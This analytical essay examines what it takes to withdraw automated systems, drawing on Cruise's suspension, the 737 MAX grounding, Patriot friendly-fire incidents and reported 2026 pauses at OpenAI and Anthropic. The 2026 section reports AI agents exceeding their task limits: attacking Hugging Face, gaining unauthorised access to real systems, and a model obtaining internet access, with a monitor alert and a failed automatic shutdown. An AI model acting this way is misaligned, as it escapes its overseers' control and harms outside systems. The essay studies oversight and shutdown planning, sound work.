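Withdrawing a robot requires someone with the authority to order it, information that reaches that person, a safe way to stop the machine and another way to do its work. It is usually too late to arrange these once something has gone wrong. California was able to take Waymo's cars off its freeways in November 2026 because the state had the legal power and its officials knew about the incidents. A driverless car can also leave a freeway at the next exit, and passengers could still travel by surface streets or with a human driver. If any one of these conditions had been missing, the order would have been much harder to give or carry out.

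### Cruise and what regulators saw

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company that General Motors largely owned. The taxi hit her too, then stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi's software then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and made the car pull over, its fallback way of stopping, while she was still underneath. The car dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injured her.

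Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what the company did next. According to the findings Cruise published, employees did not yet know about the dragging when they issued a press statement and began showing journalists an early video. Cruise's leaders knew by the next morning, but the company did not update the statement or give journalists the full video. The lawyers blamed a "myopic focus" on correcting the false story that Cruise's car had caused the accident.

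Cruise met the California DMV that same day, 3 October. In its order suspending driverless testing, the DMV states that Cruise failed to disclose the pullover manoeuvre at this meeting, and that this made it harder to assess the cars properly and in time. Luu, who has summarised the lawyers' report, records the DMV's complaint that the video Cruise played left out the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the whole video. Even if it had, its staff knew what had happened and should have told them.

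The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. Until then, any other Cruise taxi that hit someone might have made the same mistake. The department had the authority to act from the start but lacked the most important fact. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* gives two main grounds: the cars were not safe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, but the DMV told Cruise what it had to do to get the permits back and let it keep testing with safety drivers.

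Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. A month later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market. The suspension was therefore at most part of the reason. Passengers could easily do without the service because they could take other taxis.

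The lawyers' review also has gaps. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. A reader of Smith (2024) cannot tell whether General Motors, which owned Cruise and could also have ordered a stop, knew enough to do so. It would be better if the car automatically sent the regulator its complete recording of any injury crash, including everything it did until somebody switched it off. Company staff could add an explanation but would not choose what officials see.

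### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

One of the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic systems could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which air met the wing. False readings activated the system on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed on 29 October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed 132 days later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

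America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have grounded the aircraft at any time between the crashes. Instead, it reminded pilots how to counteract the system while Boeing worked on new software. An FAA analysis from December 2018, which a House committee later published, estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. Leaving the aircraft in service was a failure of judgement by people who had the power to act and a good deal of information.

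After the second crash, other countries moved first:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the aircraft. The FAA tells other authorities that it is supporting the investigation. |
| 12 March 2019 | The European Union's regulator grounds it. |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada grounds it, and the FAA orders American airlines to stop flying it. |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA lifts its order. |

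AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* counts at least 42 countries that acted before the United States. Boeing recommended a worldwide suspension as a precaution but still expressed confidence in the aircraft. The FAA attributed its decision to new evidence from the crash site and better satellite data. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) describes the order as a retreat, because the agency had repeatedly affirmed until then that the aircraft was safe.

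Two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months, which was enough evidence to justify grounding the fleet temporarily while investigators looked for the cause. The FAA had also certified the aircraft, and an organisation may be slow to conclude that it was wrong to approve a machine. Passengers in other countries were safer because their own authorities could decide independently of the FAA.

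Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was easy, but establishing when it could return was much harder. FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) took effect immediately, though planes already in the air could fly on to their destinations. Airlines could use other aircraft for some flights and cancel the rest. The review before the 737 MAX could return took 20 months.

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* describes four changes to the design and its operating procedures. New software compares two sensors and limits how far the automatic system can push the nose down, and a cockpit alert warns pilots when the sensors disagree. Crews have revised procedures, and Boeing had to reroute some wires that did not meet separation standards. The reviewers found the wiring problem, which had not caused either crash, because they looked beyond the original fault. This is a good reason not to limit a review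 to the last accident.

Airlines also had to test the sensors on every aircraft and fly each one without passengers to check that it was ready. FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) adds that pilots had to complete new training, and that a separate directive required corrections to each aircraft before it flew again. The FAA therefore cleared the design first, but each aircraft stayed grounded until its airline had met the remaining conditions. After a supplier fixes the software in a hospital's delivery robots, the hospital could likewise keep each robot out of service until it has checked the brakes and retrained the porters.

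### Patriot missiles and stopping under attack

Sometimes people cannot switch a machine off without exposing themselves to the danger it protects them from. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever its software classifies as a threat unless an operator intervenes. A ballistic missile may arrive before any slower response could stop it.

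During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. Fox News describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. But the U.S. Army says Patriots destroyed all nine ballistic missiles they engaged (*Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, 2004). The two friendly aircraft shot down made up 18% of the eleven engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable.

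The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, investigated. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, roughly 4,600 for every missile that the Patriots engaged. If the system had misidentified and fired on one flight in 10,000, it would have hit about four friendly aircraft. Designers had built the automatic mode for heavy missile attacks, but commanders used it while many friendly aircraft were flying. According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. Identification equipment also performed poorly, and crews could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

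Much of the panel's work is classified, so it is unclear how far commanders restricted automatic firing while the war continued. Any restrictions they imposed after the British aircraft was lost on 23 March did not prevent the loss of the American one on 2 April.

Commanders could not reasonably have turned every Patriot off, since soldiers on the ground depended on the system. It would have made more sense to limit automatic firing to objects on a clearly ballistic path and have a human decide about anything that might be an aircraft. Even that limit would have depended on the software's classification, and the system had mistaken the British fighter for a missile. Operators would also have needed an independent source of information and enough time to use it. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the panel's criticisms, the military deployed too many Patriots because its intelligence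 was flawed. A simpler option would have been to withdraw batteries from places that faced little threat, which would not have left anyone much less safe.

### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, stopped some of their own work in 2026 after agents exceeded the limits on their tasks. The companies decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the summer pauses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers the end of a pause that OpenAI began in September.

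| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup, and a coming model called Astra showed signs of critical hacking ability. | Research use of its most advanced models with code or internet tools, and two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release. | Individual workloads that met new security rules. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. |
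| Anthropic, from July | Its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks. | Cyber evaluations under stricter rules, and most training. Some environments were still off on 31 August. |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained internet access that it was not supposed to have. | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. | Training and internal use on 1 October, but not training of the model involved. |

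The September incident showed that OpenAI had not made sure its monitor, staff and automatic shutdown worked together to stop a training run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under a rule OpenAI had introduced a month earlier for its most serious alerts, staff must pause the run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false (Forlini, 2026). If the rule applied to this alert, the stop came about two hours late.

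Warnings had also failed to reach people who could act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Congressman Greg Casar points out in a letter to Anthropic that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has since acknowledged in its assessment of the incidents that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has added tests for it.

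Outsiders could check only part of what the companies did. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by October, when OpenAI announced that training had resumed. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR. Casar (2026) complains that Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for. Without them, nobody else could test Anthropic's claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents.

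Even the length of a pause can be hard to establish. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives 11 days, which puts the start of the pause at the incident on 20 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the announcement to Friday 25 September, six days before training resumed. Both counts may be right if OpenAI stopped different work on different days.

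These pauses were still worthwhile. OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that it then fixed. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, well before its disclosures. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and let those back only after repairs. But the companies set their own conditions for resuming, whereas an airline cannot decide for itself that a grounded aircraft is ready to fly. OpenAI would resume once it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, which outsiders cannot measure.

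### How dependence grows

People lose skills when a machine does their work, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides some of the best recent evidence. It covers four Polish centres where doctors had begun using software that points out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

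The study was observational, so changes in workload or in which patients had unassisted examinations may explain some of the fall. It also concerns software that advises doctors, not a robot that replaces them. If the effect is real, though, patients at a hospital that switched the software off would be worse off, at least for a while, than if the hospital had never introduced it. That gives managers a reason to keep a faulty system running, and the reason becomes stronger the longer they wait.

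Alternatives to robots can disappear even if everyone keeps their skills. A hospital that buys delivery robots may stop replacing porters who leave, turn their room into a charging bay and remove the trolleys. Each step saves money and looks harmless while the robots work. Eventually the hospital can't switch the robots off without leaving medicines undelivered, even though nobody decided to make it dependent on them.

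AI companies face an unusual version of this problem because they use their models to help build and guard other models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If it found a fault in the models doing this work, switching them off might leave it less able to contain the rest. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a METR study finding that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. On that estimate, giving up the help would slow that improvement by almost half.

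Commercial commitments make such a loss harder to accept. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes both companies preparing to sell shares to the public while they disagreed about pauses. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He also introduced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable.

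Amodei wants legislators to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the wait he adopted. UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. This is plausible, though a company that waited 90 days alone would also lose ground to less cautious rivals, which is why Amodei wants the rule to bind everyone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original training date. It adds that Anthropic's share prospectus had warned that safety measures could slow progress and reduce revenue.

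The same commentary reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but a stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors think of pauses. Commercial pressure does not always prevent a company from stopping, since Anthropic accepted a delay. It may have more influence on how long a pause lasts and which products it affects.

### Writing the plan before deployment

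People who plan a withdrawal before deployment still have their skills, their alternatives and some bargaining power with the supplier. A plan for the hospital's delivery robots might contain these entries (all figures are invented):

| What the plan settles | Entry for the delivery robots |
|---|---|
| Who may stop them | Any member of staff can stop one robot. The duty manager can stop all of them at any hour, without asking the supplier. |
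| What triggers a stop | Any injury, any entry into a closed area, or two similar near misses in a month. |
| Who receives the evidence | The hospital's safety officer and the supplier get the full recording at the same time. |
| How the robots stop | Each goes to a marked bay. If it cannot, it brakes clear of doors and staff push it aside. |
| Who does the work | Porters take urgent deliveries at once, and linen waits. |
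| What must happen before they return | The supplier corrects the fault, someone independent tests the correction, and staff check every robot. |
| Who bears the cost | The hospital pays no rent while a fault keeps the robots out of service. |

Rent is included because a manager who must pay for idle robots as well as extra porters will hesitate to stop the robots. A rent clause in the original contract can remove that pressure, but a hospital that asks for one after an accident will have to bargain for it. The person who approved the purchase should not decide alone when the robots return, for the same reason that passengers benefited from having more than one aviation authority.

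To know whether the alternative is adequate, the hospital has to work out how many porters it would need. Suppose the robots make 300 deliveries a day, of which 60 are urgent, and a porter can make 30 in a shift. Two porters could handle the urgent deliveries and ten could handle everything. If linen can wait two days, the hospital needs two porters available immediately and eight more from an agency within two days. Keeping two porters available might cost £60,000 a year. Before buying the robots, the hospital should subtract this cost from the expected savings, because without those porters it could not really switch the robots off.

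Fixed triggers can be crude. If a robot brushes a bed twice in a month, that may not justify stopping every robot in the hospital, so managers could respond to minor triggers by closing one corridor to robots. Managers should be free to stop the robots earlier than the plan requires, but should need someone else's agreement to keep them running after a serious trigger. Where stopping is dangerous, as it was for the Patriot crews, the plan should name a restricted mode that the crew has practised.

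A plan also needs rehearsal, as OpenAI's failed shutdown suggests. Once a month, the hospital could switch off every robot for a shift without warning the porters, and time urgent deliveries. Nobody knows exactly how much practice people need to keep a skill, so the hospital should adjust how often it holds these drills based on the results. If urgent medicines normally arrive within 15 minutes but take 40 during a drill, the hospital should hire or train more porters, and run fewer robots until a drill succeeds.
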